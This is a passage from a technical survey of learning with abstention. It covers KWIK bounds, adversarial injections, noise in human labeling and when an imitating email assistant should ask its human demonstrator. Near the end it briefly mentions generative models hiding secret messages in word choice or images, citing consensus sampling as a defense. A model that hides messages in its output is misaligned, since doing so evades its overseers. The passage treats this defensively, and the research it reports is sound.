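Szita and Szepesvári show that an efficient agnostic KWIK learner still yields an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm for agents that learn a model of their environment. But they also show that agnostic KWIK learning can be much slower than standard KWIK learning, even for simple problems.

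A function with one unknown weight shows how this can happen. If the correct value is exactly the weight times the input, one abstention on a nonzero input reveals the weight. Now suppose Δ is 0.05, the weight is between −1 and 1, inputs are between 0 and 1, and answers must be within 0.11 of the truth. An adversary starts with an input just above 0.06 and makes the correct value 0 every time. Seeing the correct value at a small input barely restricts the weight, so the learner has to abstain again whenever an input is more than 1.2 times the largest one before it. The adversary can force 16 abstentions. If answers must be within 0.101, it can force 151, and at exactly 0.1 it can force any number.

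The designer also has to know Δ. The definition doesn't help with rules that only accept or decline, because a single wrong answer is off by 1. Δ would then be 1, and an allowance of 2Δ would permit any answer.

### A limited number of exceptions

Zhang and Chaudhuri count exceptions instead of measuring distance. Under their l-bias assumption, the demonstrator's answers match some rule in the class on all but at most l inputs. In the accountant example, l is 1. Their learner expands the class to include every rule that differs from one of the original rules on at most l inputs, then runs their algorithm based on the extended Littlestone dimension.

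The learner must be allowed at least l mistakes, even if the class contains only one rule. If it is allowed fewer, it may have to abstain without limit, as in the earlier example of a demonstrator who declines all but a few strangers. Choosing answers at random doesn't help. For some infinite classes with Littlestone dimension d, the minimum rises to l + d.

If the learner may make k mistakes and k is at least l, its mistakes and abstentions together number at most e(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1−l)), where e is about 2.718. For 1,000 rules and three exceptions, this gives:

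| Mistakes allowed | Limit on mistakes plus abstentions |
|---|---|
| 2 | None |
| 3 | 10,873 |
| 4 | 429 |
| 5 | 163 |
| 6 | 107 |

These figures assume that the learner sees every label, which an unattended assistant doesn't. They also assume a fixed number of exceptions, but people keep making new ones. If the demonstrator departs from the best rule on one new kind of message in every hundred, l reaches 100 after 10,000 messages and keeps growing.

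### Rules that leave some cases to the demonstrator

Gangrade and colleagues let the rules themselves abstain. A rule might accept meetings under 30 minutes, decline those over 90 and forward the rest. It can be free of errors even if no rule could predict what the demonstrator does with an hour-long meeting.

The learner is compared with the rule that makes no mistakes during the run and forwards the fewest messages. Such a rule always exists because the class includes the rule that forwards everything. The learner's excess abstentions are the number of messages it forwards beyond that rule's total. Abstaining can therefore be the right permanent response to some messages, whereas in KWIK it is a temporary step towards an answer. On messages that no function in the class fits well, an agnostic KWIK learner may eventually answer with an error of up to about 2Δ, while this learner is supposed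 to keep forwarding them.

Like an unattended imitator, the learner sees a label only when it abstains. With the spot checks described earlier, it makes on the order of T^μ mistakes and T^(1−μ) excess abstentions over T messages, up to logarithmic factors, for any μ between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. No learner can improve on both exponents, even if the messages are random. To see why, suppose one rule answers a certain kind of message and another abstains. A learner that seldom abstains on such messages can't tell whether the answers are right. If it abstains unnecessarily an average of 100 times over 10,000 messages when the answers are always right, it makes an average of at least 12 mistakes in a similar case where the answers are wrong 1 percent of the time.

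That method's limit on mistakes is very high when there are many rules, so Gangrade and colleagues also give a weighted version whose limits grow only with the logarithm of the number of rules. It penalizes each rule for mistakes that the spot checks reveal and, much less heavily, for every message the rule would forward. Rules with lower total penalties get more weight, and the learner follows a rule drawn at random according to these weights.

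Suppose there are 1,024 rules and a million messages, and the best error-free rule forwards 10,000 of them. With 5 percent spot checks and a penalty of 0.001 for forwarding, the weighted version makes at most 677 mistakes and 63,863 excess abstentions on average. However, these bounds grow faster with T, the number of messages. If the designer wants mistakes and excess abstentions to have the same exponent, the best guarantee is T^(2/3) instead of √T.

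Gangrade and colleagues tested their learner on image recognition and gas-sensor data, where each of the 600 rules made some errors. They therefore discarded a rule only when its observed errors exceeded a small tolerance. The learner abstained about as often as the rule with the fewest mistakes, or less often, and the mistakes it made beyond that rule's were a small share of its answers. Their theory doesn't cover this relaxed version.

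### Random messages with injections

Another approach is to limit the adversary's influence over the inputs. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model in which an adversary injects inputs into a random stream, and the learner can abstain on the injected inputs without penalty. The paper compares the learner to a doctor who declines to diagnose unfamiliar symptoms, and to a self-driving car that hands control to the driver in weather it wasn't trained on. The model still assumes that some hypothesis is exactly right, and the learner sees every label.

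A learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs can do very well. Suppose the assistant is learning a limit on meeting length over 10,000 messages and knows how often each length occurs in ordinary messages. Its past mistakes have narrowed the limit to a range of lengths, within which either answer could be right. For this kind of rule, the method of Blanchard and colleagues guesses as long as an ordinary message has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling in that range. It chooses the answer that, if correct, would leave more of the range uncertain, so a mistake always eliminates the larger part. Once the chance is well below 1 in 10,000, the assistant abstains on messages in the range because they are probably injections.

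A learner that doesn't know the distribution can't make this judgment. Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that such a learner's mistakes and counted abstentions can total at least on the order of √T, even for a class with VC dimension 1. Their proof arranges the inputs in a tree. For a million messages, the tree could have 1,000 levels, with 1,000 branches at each point. Each rule accepts the inputs on one path from the root and rejects all others.

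The messages come in 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Each block draws at random from the 1,000 inputs directly below one point on the true path, and only one of those inputs is acceptable. One randomly chosen block is ordinary mail, and the adversary injects the rest. Abstentions count only on ordinary mail, which the learner can't tell from injected messages, so each abstention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting. Until the acceptable input appears in a block, declining a message also has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Whatever the learner does, its errors total on the order of 1,000. If the learner knew the distribution, Blanchard and colleagues' method would guarantee at most 48 mistakes and an average of at most two counted abstentions.

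Yu and Blanchard's guarantee for classes of finite VC dimension comes from an algorithm that runs a separate learner for each possible guess about which past inputs were ordinary, then combines the results. For any α up to 1/3, it makes at most on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and T^(1−α) counted abstentions, ignoring other factors. The two bounds are equal at T^(3/4), or about 32,000 for a million messages. Blanchard and colleagues later reduced the T^(3/4) rate to √T, which Edelman and Goel had shown to be unavoidable.

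These general results assume that the adversary fixes its injections in advance, but correspondents can react to an assistant's replies. Yu and Blanchard's guarantee against an adversary that reacts requires additional structure in the hypothesis class. Linear rules have this structure, but whether finite VC dimension alone is enough was left open.

### Brackets

All these results assume that some rule in the class gives every label correctly. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* relaxes this assumption for threshold rules by allowing random errors in the labels. Montasser allows arbitrary labels, even those chosen by an adversary that reacts to the learner, and limits how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best rule in the class.

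His method uses brackets. A bracket is a pair of rules, one strict and one lenient, where the lenient rule accepts everything the strict one does. Limits of 40 and 50 minutes form a bracket around every limit between them. The bracket gives an answer when its two rules agree and abstains when they differ.

When a bracket's strict and lenient rules agree, every rule between them gives the same answer, so the bracket is wrong only where every rule inside it is also wrong. This holds whatever the labels are, so one unusual reply can't mislead the bracket the way it misleads enumeration.

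The algorithm works as follows:

1. It divides the stream into blocks and abstains throughout the first.
2. At the start of each later block, it builds a set of brackets that together contain every rule in the class. The two rules in each bracket must agree on every message so far.
3. Within the block, it gives each bracket a weight that falls with every mistake, and follows a bracket drawn at random by weight.

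Injected messages can't spoil the brackets, because if a bracket's strict and lenient rules agree on the whole history, they also agree on the ordinary messages in it. The algorithm doesn't have to identify which messages those are. If the rules come from a class of finite VC dimension and the history contains enough ordinary messages, the two rules will seldom disagree on a new ordinary message.

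When the hypotheses are limits on meeting length and a million messages are divided into blocks of 10,000, the bound is roughly 27,000 more mistakes than the best limit makes. The algorithm makes up to about 20,000 counted abstentions before it has seen enough ordinary messages, and relatively few afterwards.

For linear rules (halfspaces) with d features and T messages, extra mistakes are at most on the order of √(T^(1+α) · d · log(dT)), and counted abstentions are at most on the order of T^(1−α) + d² · log d · log² T. With α = 1/3, both grow like T^(2/3), apart from logarithms and factors of d. For ten features and a million messages, the formulas give about 130,000 extra mistakes and 54,000 counted abstentions, ignoring constants. If the best rule makes only 1,000 mistakes, a refined bound lowers the 130,000 to about 21,000. If it makes none, the bounds allow both mistakes and counted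 abstentions to grow like √T.

Some classes with VC dimension 2 need arbitrarily many brackets, so finite VC dimension alone doesn't guarantee a manageable number. Montasser's results do, however, cover neural networks whose units output only 0 or 1.

The comparison with the best rule is also more lenient than it seems, because it counts that rule's mistakes on all messages, including those on which the learner abstained. If the best rule would have made 5,000 mistakes on those messages, the learner may make 5,000 more on the messages it answers. Montasser's "censored" version removes this allowance by comparing the two only on messages the learner answers, and it achieves nearly the same rates.

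### What carries over to an imitator

In the censored version, the learner sees labels only when it answers, unlike an imitator, which sees them only when it asks. *Online Learning with Abstention* also gives regret guarantees for this version without assuming realizability. Gangrade and colleagues consider both feedback patterns reasonable but find it unclear what results for one imply about the other.

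Part of Montasser's guarantee carries over. His main algorithm builds its brackets from the messages alone, and the limit on counted abstentions holds for every bracket it builds. An imitator sees every message, so it can achieve the same limit without any labels. The limit on mistakes depends on lowering the weight of brackets whose answers are wrong, and an unattended assistant doesn't find out which answers are wrong.

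Random queries could supply the missing labels. Within each block, the brackets play the role of the advisers in label-efficient prediction. The bound for that setting suggests that querying 10 percent of messages would be enough, but the guaranteed maximum number of extra mistakes would rise about sixfold. For limits on meeting length, that maximum would be about 170,000 extra mistakes in a million messages, and the learner would also ask about 100,000 questions.

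The method for a known distribution is harder to adapt. It guesses while its uncertainty is large, because it then learns the most from a mistake, and abstains only when it has little left to learn. An unattended assistant would learn nothing from guessing, so it would have to forward those messages instead.

The assumption that abstaining carries no penalty doesn't apply here either, because the demonstrator has to answer the injected messages that the assistant forwards. Gangrade and colleagues' measure likewise excludes any message that the best error-free rule would also forward.

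## Do human demonstrators err in the way the theory assumes?

Guarantees that hold for arbitrary labels permit a great many mistakes. The stronger guarantees for noisy labels, such as those in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, assume that the demonstrator's errors follow a simple pattern. Most of them rely on some or all of these assumptions:

| Assumption about the demonstrator | What the learner gains from it |
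|---|---|
| Each answer to the same kind of message is an independent draw | Averaging many answers removes the errors |
| The right answer is always the likeliest | The average settles on the right answer |
| Her error rates stay the same | Old answers remain good evidence |
| Near-ties are rare | Few messages need many answers |

Researchers can test these assumptions by having several people label the same item, or one person label it twice.

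### Many labelers, one item

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) presents CIFAR-10H, a dataset of 511,400 human judgments of 10,000 tiny photographs. Each of 2,571 people sorted 200 images into ten categories, such as cat, deer and truck, so about 51 people judged each image. Their accuracy averaged 94.9 percent, according to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026). At that average, half or more of the people who judged an image can have been wrong on at most about a tenth of the images, so near-ties were fairly rare.

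The assumption that people err independently is less accurate. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues created a dataset called CIFAR-10N by paying three workers to label each of 50,000 similar images. About 18 percent of single labels were wrong, and the majority label was wrong for 9.03 percent of images. If workers had erred independently and at the same rate on every image, the majority would have been wrong on at most 8.3 percent of images, even if all wrong answers for an image had named the same category. The errors therefore cluster on particular images. On about 240 images, all three workers chose the same wrong category (unless the reference label was itself wrong), and a learner that saw only their answers would have had no reason to doubt them.

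In a harder version with 100 categories, 40 percent of labels were wrong. For pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common answer was wrong. So for at least some of those pictures, workers were more likely to give a particular wrong label than the right one, and collecting more answers from the same workers would only have reinforced the error.

People who label the output of language models usually choose the better of two replies, with no reference answer to check their choice against. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair. Annotators clearly disagreed on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in the other dataset. Over 75 percent of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an ambiguous request, so most were differences of taste or interpretation rather than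 mistakes.

In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two screened experts compared each pair of replies. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed 50.1 percent of the time. Even among the 2,885 pairs on which the two members of each group agreed, the groups preferred opposite replies 9.2 percent of the time. Other people's answers are therefore a doubtful way to correct one demonstrator's errors, because those people may want something else.

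### The same person, asked again

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply both times in 68 percent of cases. If every pair had the same odds and the two choices were independent, a person who picks her likelier answer 80 percent of the time would repeat her choice this often, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The margin between her two answers would then be 60 percentage points, which is wide enough for most of the selective sampling algorithms.

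People's consistency depends heavily on the task. A single expert who annotated the grammar of medieval Latin documents for *Correction as Annotation* (2026) made the same decision 99 to 100 percent of the time when nearly identical phrases recurred weeks or months later. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labeled their reactions to a turn of phrase in research papers. On 80 hidden repeats, one gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. When raters for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) saw pairs of texts again in reversed order, their scores changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Her inbox probably contains both extremes, since she answers some invitations by a settled rule and others according to her mood.

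A person can score high on such a test and still give wrong answers, because someone who misreads the same kind of message every time is consistent.

### Fatigue and suggestion

Some labelers' error rates change within an hour, though the theory assumes they are fixed. One CIFAR-10H participant was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, while another improved, declined in the second half and partly recovered. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* chose these two because they changed so much, so they don't show how common such changes are. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through seven batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 to as much as 1.9, mainly because two of them repeated labels more and more, and agreement fell most steeply in the same late batches. One of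 the two people who labeled phrases in research papers also used the label "annoying" for 5.6 percent of the items from recent papers in one batch and 10 percent in another, labeled on a different day.

Drift of this kind harms a learner that asks most of its questions early and then stops. It learns how the demonstrator answers while fresh, or before warming up, and has no later labels that could show a change.

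People can also adopt an answer that someone else attributes to them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot replies and then explain the choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected, labeled as their selection. They failed to notice 91 percent of the time, and many went on to praise the rejected reply. The participants didn't expect a swap and couldn't see the two replies side by side, and a demonstrator knows her own calendar better than they knew those texts. Still, in any scheme where she audits the assistant's replies, she may approve a wrong one because it looks like something she decided. Asking for her answer before showing her the assistant's would avoid the problem but give her more work.

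### Hard questions get the worst answers

Suppose the demonstrator gives a wrong answer to 2 percent of easy messages and 40 percent of hard ones, and one message in ten is hard. Then 5.8 percent of the learner's labels are wrong if it asks about messages at random, and 40 percent are wrong if it asks only about hard ones. Enumeration keeps the true rule only if every label is right. The chance that it does so is 30 percent after 20 questions about random messages, but about 1 in 27,000 after 20 questions about hard messages.

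Asking the demonstrator repeatedly helps only if her errors are independent. If they are, the majority of about 65 answers to one kind of hard message is wrong only 5 percent of the time. If she makes the same error every time, 65 answers are no better than one. They are arguably worse, because a sampler that treats consistent answers as a sign of expertise, like that of Dekel and colleagues, would stop asking her.

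Wu's experiments with reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences, suggest that wrong labels on close calls also do more damage. Wu reversed 30 percent of the training labels. The smaller of two models changed its preference on 40 percent of pairs when the reversed labels were those of the closest pairs, compared with 23 percent when they were those of the clearest.

The evidence that people err most on hard cases is mixed. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports lower agreement between annotators when the systems they compare are close in quality. But in Jha's study, experts and crowd workers diverged about as often for closely matched models as for widely separated ones. The overall gap between two models is a crude guide to how close two particular replies are, and people's own sense of difficulty may be a better one. In the three-day test, people repeated 74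 percent of strong preferences and 59 percent of slight ones, although 75 comparisons are too few to be sure of the difference. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found more disagreement among annotators who had gone back and forth between the two replies at least twice.

DAgger faces the same difficulty in states the demonstrator seldom sees, though RAVIOLI's weaker margin assumption avoids part of it.

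### Labelers who may abstain

If hesitation is a sign of a bad label, the demonstrator could be allowed to say "I don't know" as well. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, study a labeler who may answer wrongly or abstain, and who abstains more often the closer an input is to the boundary between the two labels. For a limit on meeting length, their algorithm keeps an interval that should contain the limit and repeats these steps:

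1. It asks many times about the points one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way along the interval.
2. If she answers significantly more often at the first point than at the midpoint, the limit must be nearer the midpoint, and the algorithm discards the first quarter of the interval. It treats the last quarter in the same way.
3. If her actual answers at either outer point favor one label clearly enough, it uses those instead.

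A labeler who abstains can be far more useful than one who gives noisy answers. Suppose lengths are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and a meeting's length is 0.01 from the limit. One labeler always answers but tosses a coin 99 percent of the time, so she is right 50.5 percent of the time. The learner needs on the order of 1/0.01², or 10,000, answers from her to tell which side of the limit the meeting is on. Another labeler abstains 99 percent of the time and never errs. She answers about once in 100 queries, and one answer is enough. Yan and colleagues prove that these two rates are close to the best possible, and their algorithm doesn't need to know in advance how often the labeler errs or abstains.

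The saving disappears if her abstention rate is flat around the limit, because a person who is equally unsure about everything from 30 to 60 minutes reveals nothing about where in that range her limit lies. The algorithm also makes up its own questions and repeats them, which an email assistant can't do because it can only forward the messages that arrive. The algorithm also needs the repeated answers to be independent.

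Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks*, drop that last requirement for abstentions. Their labeler has blind spots, and asking her again about an item in a blind spot never helps. The learner starts with a prior over rules and another over where the blind spots are, and updates both after each question. Since an abstention uses up part of a fixed budget, the learner has to consider how likely she is to answer. If the rules split evenly on an item and the learner expects her to abstain with probability r, the item's score is 1 − r² − (1 − r)²/2. This is 0.5 if she is sure to answer, 0.67 if r is one third and 0.19 if r is 90 percent. Items she will probably answer, but might not, score highest because her response also shows what she can answer. On average over the priors, the chosen questions achieve at least 63 percent of the best possible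 value on a measure of how far they narrow down both the rule and the blind spots. But the method assumes that any label she gives is correct, so it doesn't protect against an error she always repeats.

In *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, Zhu and Nowak (2022) let the learner abstain on near-ties, which an ordinary sampler can keep asking about indefinitely. Their learner computes a range of plausible probabilities for "accept". It abstains without requesting a label if the whole range is within γ of one half, and asks only if the range includes one half and extends beyond that band. With random inputs, the bound on the number of labels grows with 1/γ², so reducing γ from 10 percentage points to 1 multiplies the bound by 100. The bound grows only slowly as the permitted error shrinks.

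In their model, the penalty for abstaining is slightly smaller than the expected penalty for a random guess. But an email assistant that abstained would still send the demonstrator every email on which she is almost equally likely to choose either action. If its task is to behave as she does, it could toss a coin for those emails instead.

### Is her variation the target or the noise?

If an imitator's goal is to copy the demonstrator, none of her labels are wrong, and her inconsistency is part of what it has to learn. Peterson and colleagues took this view of their images and trained classifiers on the full spread of people's answers. The classifiers also became slightly better at naming the correct category, because people's confusions carry information about which things look alike. Accuracy on the least familiar set of images rose from 49.4 to 51.4 percent.

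Cohen and colleagues' Bayesian imitator copies the demonstrator in this sense. If a policy on its list includes her slips and even her fatigue, its guarantees protect against doing worse than she does, but not against her own errors. If she approves one fake invoice in 200, the imitator may approve them at the same rate without asking.

Current simulations of individuals vary too little in their answers to be copies of those people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 200 people answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. A language model given their interviews also answered twice as each person. On a social survey, people repeated 80 percent of their answers and the simulations repeated 96 percent. In economic games, people repeated 53 percent of their choices and the simulations repeated 89 percent.

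Researchers often score a simulation against the person's own consistency. Participants in *Twin-2K-500* (2025) matched their earlier answers with an average accuracy of 81.72 percent. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports an accuracy of 71.7 percent for its simulated twins, which is about 87.7 percent of the human figure. This ratio is a poor measure of copying, because it can exceed 100 percent. If a person gives the likelier of two answers 80 percent of the time, she repeats herself 68 percent of the time. An assistant that always gives the likelier answer would match her 80 percent of the time and so score 118 percent, while reproducing none of her variation.

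If the assistant should instead do what she would endorse on reflection, the variation in her answers is noise, and the assumptions in the table matter again. Her systematic errors matter too, and the assistant can't detect them from her answers alone. Suppose one demonstrator declines all calls from Tokyo because she dislikes late meetings, and another declines them because she always miscalculates the time difference. They give identical answers, so the assistant can't tell which of them it works for, however many invitations it forwards. It needs other evidence, such as the demonstrator's answer when the invitation states the local time.

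*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking whether people answer consistently by repeating an item later, rewording it or changing the order of the options. In one existing dataset, people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100, and 16.7 percent of their ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. These checks miss anyone who misunderstands the question in the same way each time.

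The variation may not be symmetric around an endorsed answer either. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. Some of the 13-point gap could arise because raters who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent.

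Sometimes a demonstrator may have no answer she would endorse. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting from a chatbot, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange, and judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of them. Asking such a person again would produce another number, and a learner that averaged the numbers would become steadily more confident of a preference the person doesn't have.

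## Should an imitator ask about each word, each action or the whole task?

The guarantees are stated in terms of rounds, and the designer decides what a round is. For the email assistant, it could be a token (the word or piece of a word that a language model writes in one step), a message or a whole negotiation. Suppose the assistant writes replies of 1,000 tokens and has an independent 0.1 percent chance of asking at each token. It asks once per reply on average, and about 63 percent of its replies (1 − 0.999^1000) contain at least one question.

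The choice also affects what the theorems guarantee. In the main theorem of Cohen and colleagues, the limit on queries grows with the number of possible actions. If each complete reply counted as one action, an assistant choosing between two tokens at each of 1,000 positions would have 2^1000 (about 10^301) possible actions, and the limit would be too large to be useful.

### Two invitations in one email

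Suppose one email contains two invitations, and the assistant has two plausible policies for the demonstrator. Policy A accepts the first invitation with probability 90 percent and the second with probability 80 percent. Policy B accepts the first with probability 80 percent and the second with probability 90 percent. If the assistant applies the minimum-probability rule to one invitation at a time, it gives each answer with the lower of the two policies' probabilities. For each invitation, it accepts with probability 80 percent, declines with probability 10 percent and asks with the remaining 10 percent. It asks the demonstrator at least once in 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent of such emails.

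It could instead apply the rule to both answers together:

| Answers | Policy A | Policy B | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Accept only the first | 18% | 8% | 8% |
| Accept only the second | 8% | 18% | 8% |
| Decline both | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The minimums add up to 90 percent, so the assistant asks about only 10 percent of emails. Most of the difference comes from the first row. The policies differ on each invitation but give the same figure for how often she accepts both, and step-by-step asking doesn't take this into account.

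The demonstrator does the same amount of work either way. With separate questions, she answers an average of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 invitations per email. With joint questions, she answers both invitations in 10 percent of emails, which also averages 0.2. In general, if the steps are independent, asking about the whole sequence never interrupts her more often than asking about each step, but it never reduces the average number of actions she takes.

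Speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models, relies on the same effect. A small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them, in such a way that the final text follows the large model's probabilities exactly. *Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding* (Sun, Mendlovic and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two possible tokens, X and Y. The small model writes X two thirds of the time, and the large model writes it one third of the time. Checking a two-token draft one token at a time keeps 10/9 tokens on average, while a check that uses the probabilities of all four possible pairs keeps 12/9.

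Calculating the probability of every possible sequence is usually infeasible, so their method uses only the probabilities along the drafted path. It keeps 11/9 tokens on average in the example, because a later token can make up for an earlier doubtful one, but not the reverse. In their tests, it made text generation 5 to 8 percent faster.

### Interruptions and actions

Whether fewer interruptions are worth more work per interruption depends on how long it takes the demonstrator to switch tasks. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the burden on a robot's supervisor as

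burden = s · (number of switches) + (number of actions),

where s is the time one switch takes, in units of the time one action takes. Each interruption involves two switches, one in each direction. A supervisor who takes over ten times for two actions each has a burden of 20s + 20, compared with 4s + 20 if she takes over twice for ten actions each.

The same formula applies to the 1,000-token replies. Suppose there are only two possible tokens at each position, and one policy writes the first with probability 50.05 percent and the other with probability 49.95 percent. If the assistant asks token by token, the demonstrator supplies one token per reply on average, for a burden of about 2s + 1. If it asks about whole replies, it asks for only about 2.5 percent of them, but she then writes all 1,000 tokens, so the burden is about 0.05s + 25. Asking about whole replies is therefore less burdensome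 if a switch takes her longer than writing about 12 tokens, as it probably would.

*LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing instructions, lists two further drawbacks of asking. Work may stop while the agent waits for an answer, and too many questions reduce the user's trust.

### Long answers

The figure of 2.5 percent depends on the policies being almost identical. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* warns that independently trained models may have very little overlap on long outputs, where overlap is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lowest probability any of the models gives that output. Even differences in punctuation can cause this. Suppose a text contains 100 lists, and one model puts a comma before the final "and" 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. If each model's choice is independent from list to list, their overlap is only 4.4 percent,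 so the assistant would ask about almost every text. But a good language model tends to keep to the convention it started with. If both models always did so, the overlap would be 80 percent for any number of lists.

The paper's algorithm can make several attempts before it abstains. In its strictest version, the probability of an unsafe output is at most the number of attempts times the safest model's probability of producing one. With an overlap of 4.4 percent, 50 attempts would lower the abstention rate to about 11 percent but allow up to 50 times the safest model's risk.

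In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The algorithm never returned any of those pictures. It abstained on 37 percent of prompts when it had one attempt and on none when it had four. However, the other two sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely.

Another approach gives each whole answer a confidence score and abstains if the score is below a threshold. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) learns the threshold from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A rating applies to every threshold that would have let the same answer through, so one rating can update many thresholds. With 1,000 candidate thresholds, this lowers the bound on regret by a factor of about 32. The guarantee limits the share of wrong answers among those the model gives, even if users choose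 questions to provoke errors.

In a simulated conversation of 15,000 questions, GPT-5.4 gave the answers and a smaller model rated them. The target error rate was 10 percent. The actual rate was about 11 percent with the method and 19 percent without abstention. At 95 percent confidence, the theorem only limits the error rate on a run of this length to about 21 percent at best, and the limit is higher if the model often abstains.

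The target also applies to the whole stream of questions rather than to each kind of question separately. In another experiment with the same target, four fifths of the questions came from the harder of two sets, and the error rate reached 13.8 percent. An imitator would also need different feedback, because the model receives these ratings only when it answers.

### Different words, same meaning

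Suppose both policies are certain to accept an invitation. Policy A writes "Happy to join" 90 percent of the time and "I'll be there" otherwise, and policy B does the reverse. If the assistant compares exact wording, each reply's lower probability is 10 percent. These add up to 20 percent, so the assistant asks the other 80 percent of the time, even though the policies agree on the decision. It would never ask if it first grouped the replies by meaning, because both policies would then give the same answer with certainty.

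Exact probabilities also penalize length. If every token has a probability of 90 percent, a five-token reply has a probability of 59 percent and a twenty-token reply 12 percent. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, avoid both problems by turning a robot's next step into a multiple-choice question. A language model writes four options with different meanings, and a fifth option stands for anything not listed. The model then picks a letter, and the robot uses each letter's probability. To handle wording, Lee and colleagues instead generate five answers to the same question and have a second model judge how far these support the answer they are scoring.

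Grouping by meaning weakens the guarantee, because the assistant may use wording the demonstrator never would. "I suppose I can come" also accepts an invitation, but it may offend the host. Comparing only meanings would also miss secret messages in the choice of words, one of the dangers *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* is meant to address. The paper suggests that large models could supply short hints and a small, trusted model could write the output. Similarly, the email assistant could apply the minimum-probability rule to "accept" and "decline" and use the demonstrator's own standard replies for the wording.

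### Asking about part of an answer

For outputs with several parts, KWIK learning can use what Li and colleagues call the cross-product algorithm, which returns ⊥ ("I don't know") for the whole output if any part is unknown. Its limit on abstentions is the sum of the limits for the parts.

Suppose the assistant fills in booking forms with ten fields and may need up to 20 answers to learn each field. It then forwards at most 200 forms. In the worst case, each of those forms has only one unknown field. If the demonstrator completes whole forms, she fills in 2,000 fields, 1,800 of which the assistant already knew. Asking only for the unknown fields would save her that work but still interrupt her 200 times. If the unknown fields always occurred together, the assistant would need to forward only 20 forms. Unlike the policies' differences over the two invitations, unknown fields can't cancel each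 other out, because a KWIK learner has to get every field right.

In *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, Rayan and Tewari (2025) compared three ways for a small language model to get a larger one's help in writing news summaries of up to 20 tokens. The small model could hand over single tokens, everything from a chosen point onwards, or the whole summary. They measured how much each method improved the trade-off between summary quality and the number of tokens handed over, relative to handing over at random.

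| What the small model hands over | Best improvement over random |
|---|---|
| Single tokens | 7.6% |
| Everything from a chosen point onwards | 2.4% |
| The whole summary | 0.4% |

The last two results are smaller than their standard deviations across five runs, so only the advantage of single tokens is clear. The measure also favors single tokens because it counts the tokens the larger model writes, not how often it takes over. A larger model can easily supply one word in the middle of a sentence it didn't start, but a person would have to read the sentence first and would probably prefer to finish it.

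### When someone replies between steps

The assistant could treat the two invitations as one decision because nobody responded between its answers. When it negotiates with a conference venue, it can't write its second message until the venue replies to the first, and it can't take back what it has sent. If it waits until the end to compare whole negotiations, it discovers any disagreement too late to change its messages.

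Deciding at the start doesn't work either. Suppose the two policies agree except when the venue demands a deposit, which happens in 10 percent of negotiations, and then they give opposite answers. Their overlap on whole negotiations is 90 percent, so the assistant would hand over 10 percent of negotiations before they began. But it couldn't know which ones would involve a deposit, so nine out of ten deposit demands would arise in negotiations it had kept. Asking step by step also interrupts the demonstrator in 10 percent of negotiations, but always when the deposit comes up. To calculate the overlap, the assistant would also need to know how often venues demand deposits. The imitator of Cohen and colleagues applies its rule at each step, so it doesn't need to predict how others will respond.

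Ren and colleagues combine step-by-step questions with a guarantee for the whole task:

1. The designer collects about 400 example tasks, with the correct action for every step.
2. For each task, the designer records the lowest probability that the language model gives to any correct action.
3. The designer sets a threshold that this lowest probability exceeds in, say, 90 percent of tasks, with a small allowance for sampling error.
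4. In a new task, the robot lists the options above the threshold at each step. It acts if there is only one and otherwise asks a person to choose.

If the lowest probability exceeds the threshold, the correct action is on the list at every step. The robot therefore completes about 90 percent of new tasks, if they come from the same distribution as the examples and the person always chooses correctly. If the designer instead set a separate threshold for each step and added up the failure rates, a ten-step task would require a failure rate of at most 1 percent per step. Ren and colleagues report that their robots needed 10 to 24 percent less help than robots using other methods.

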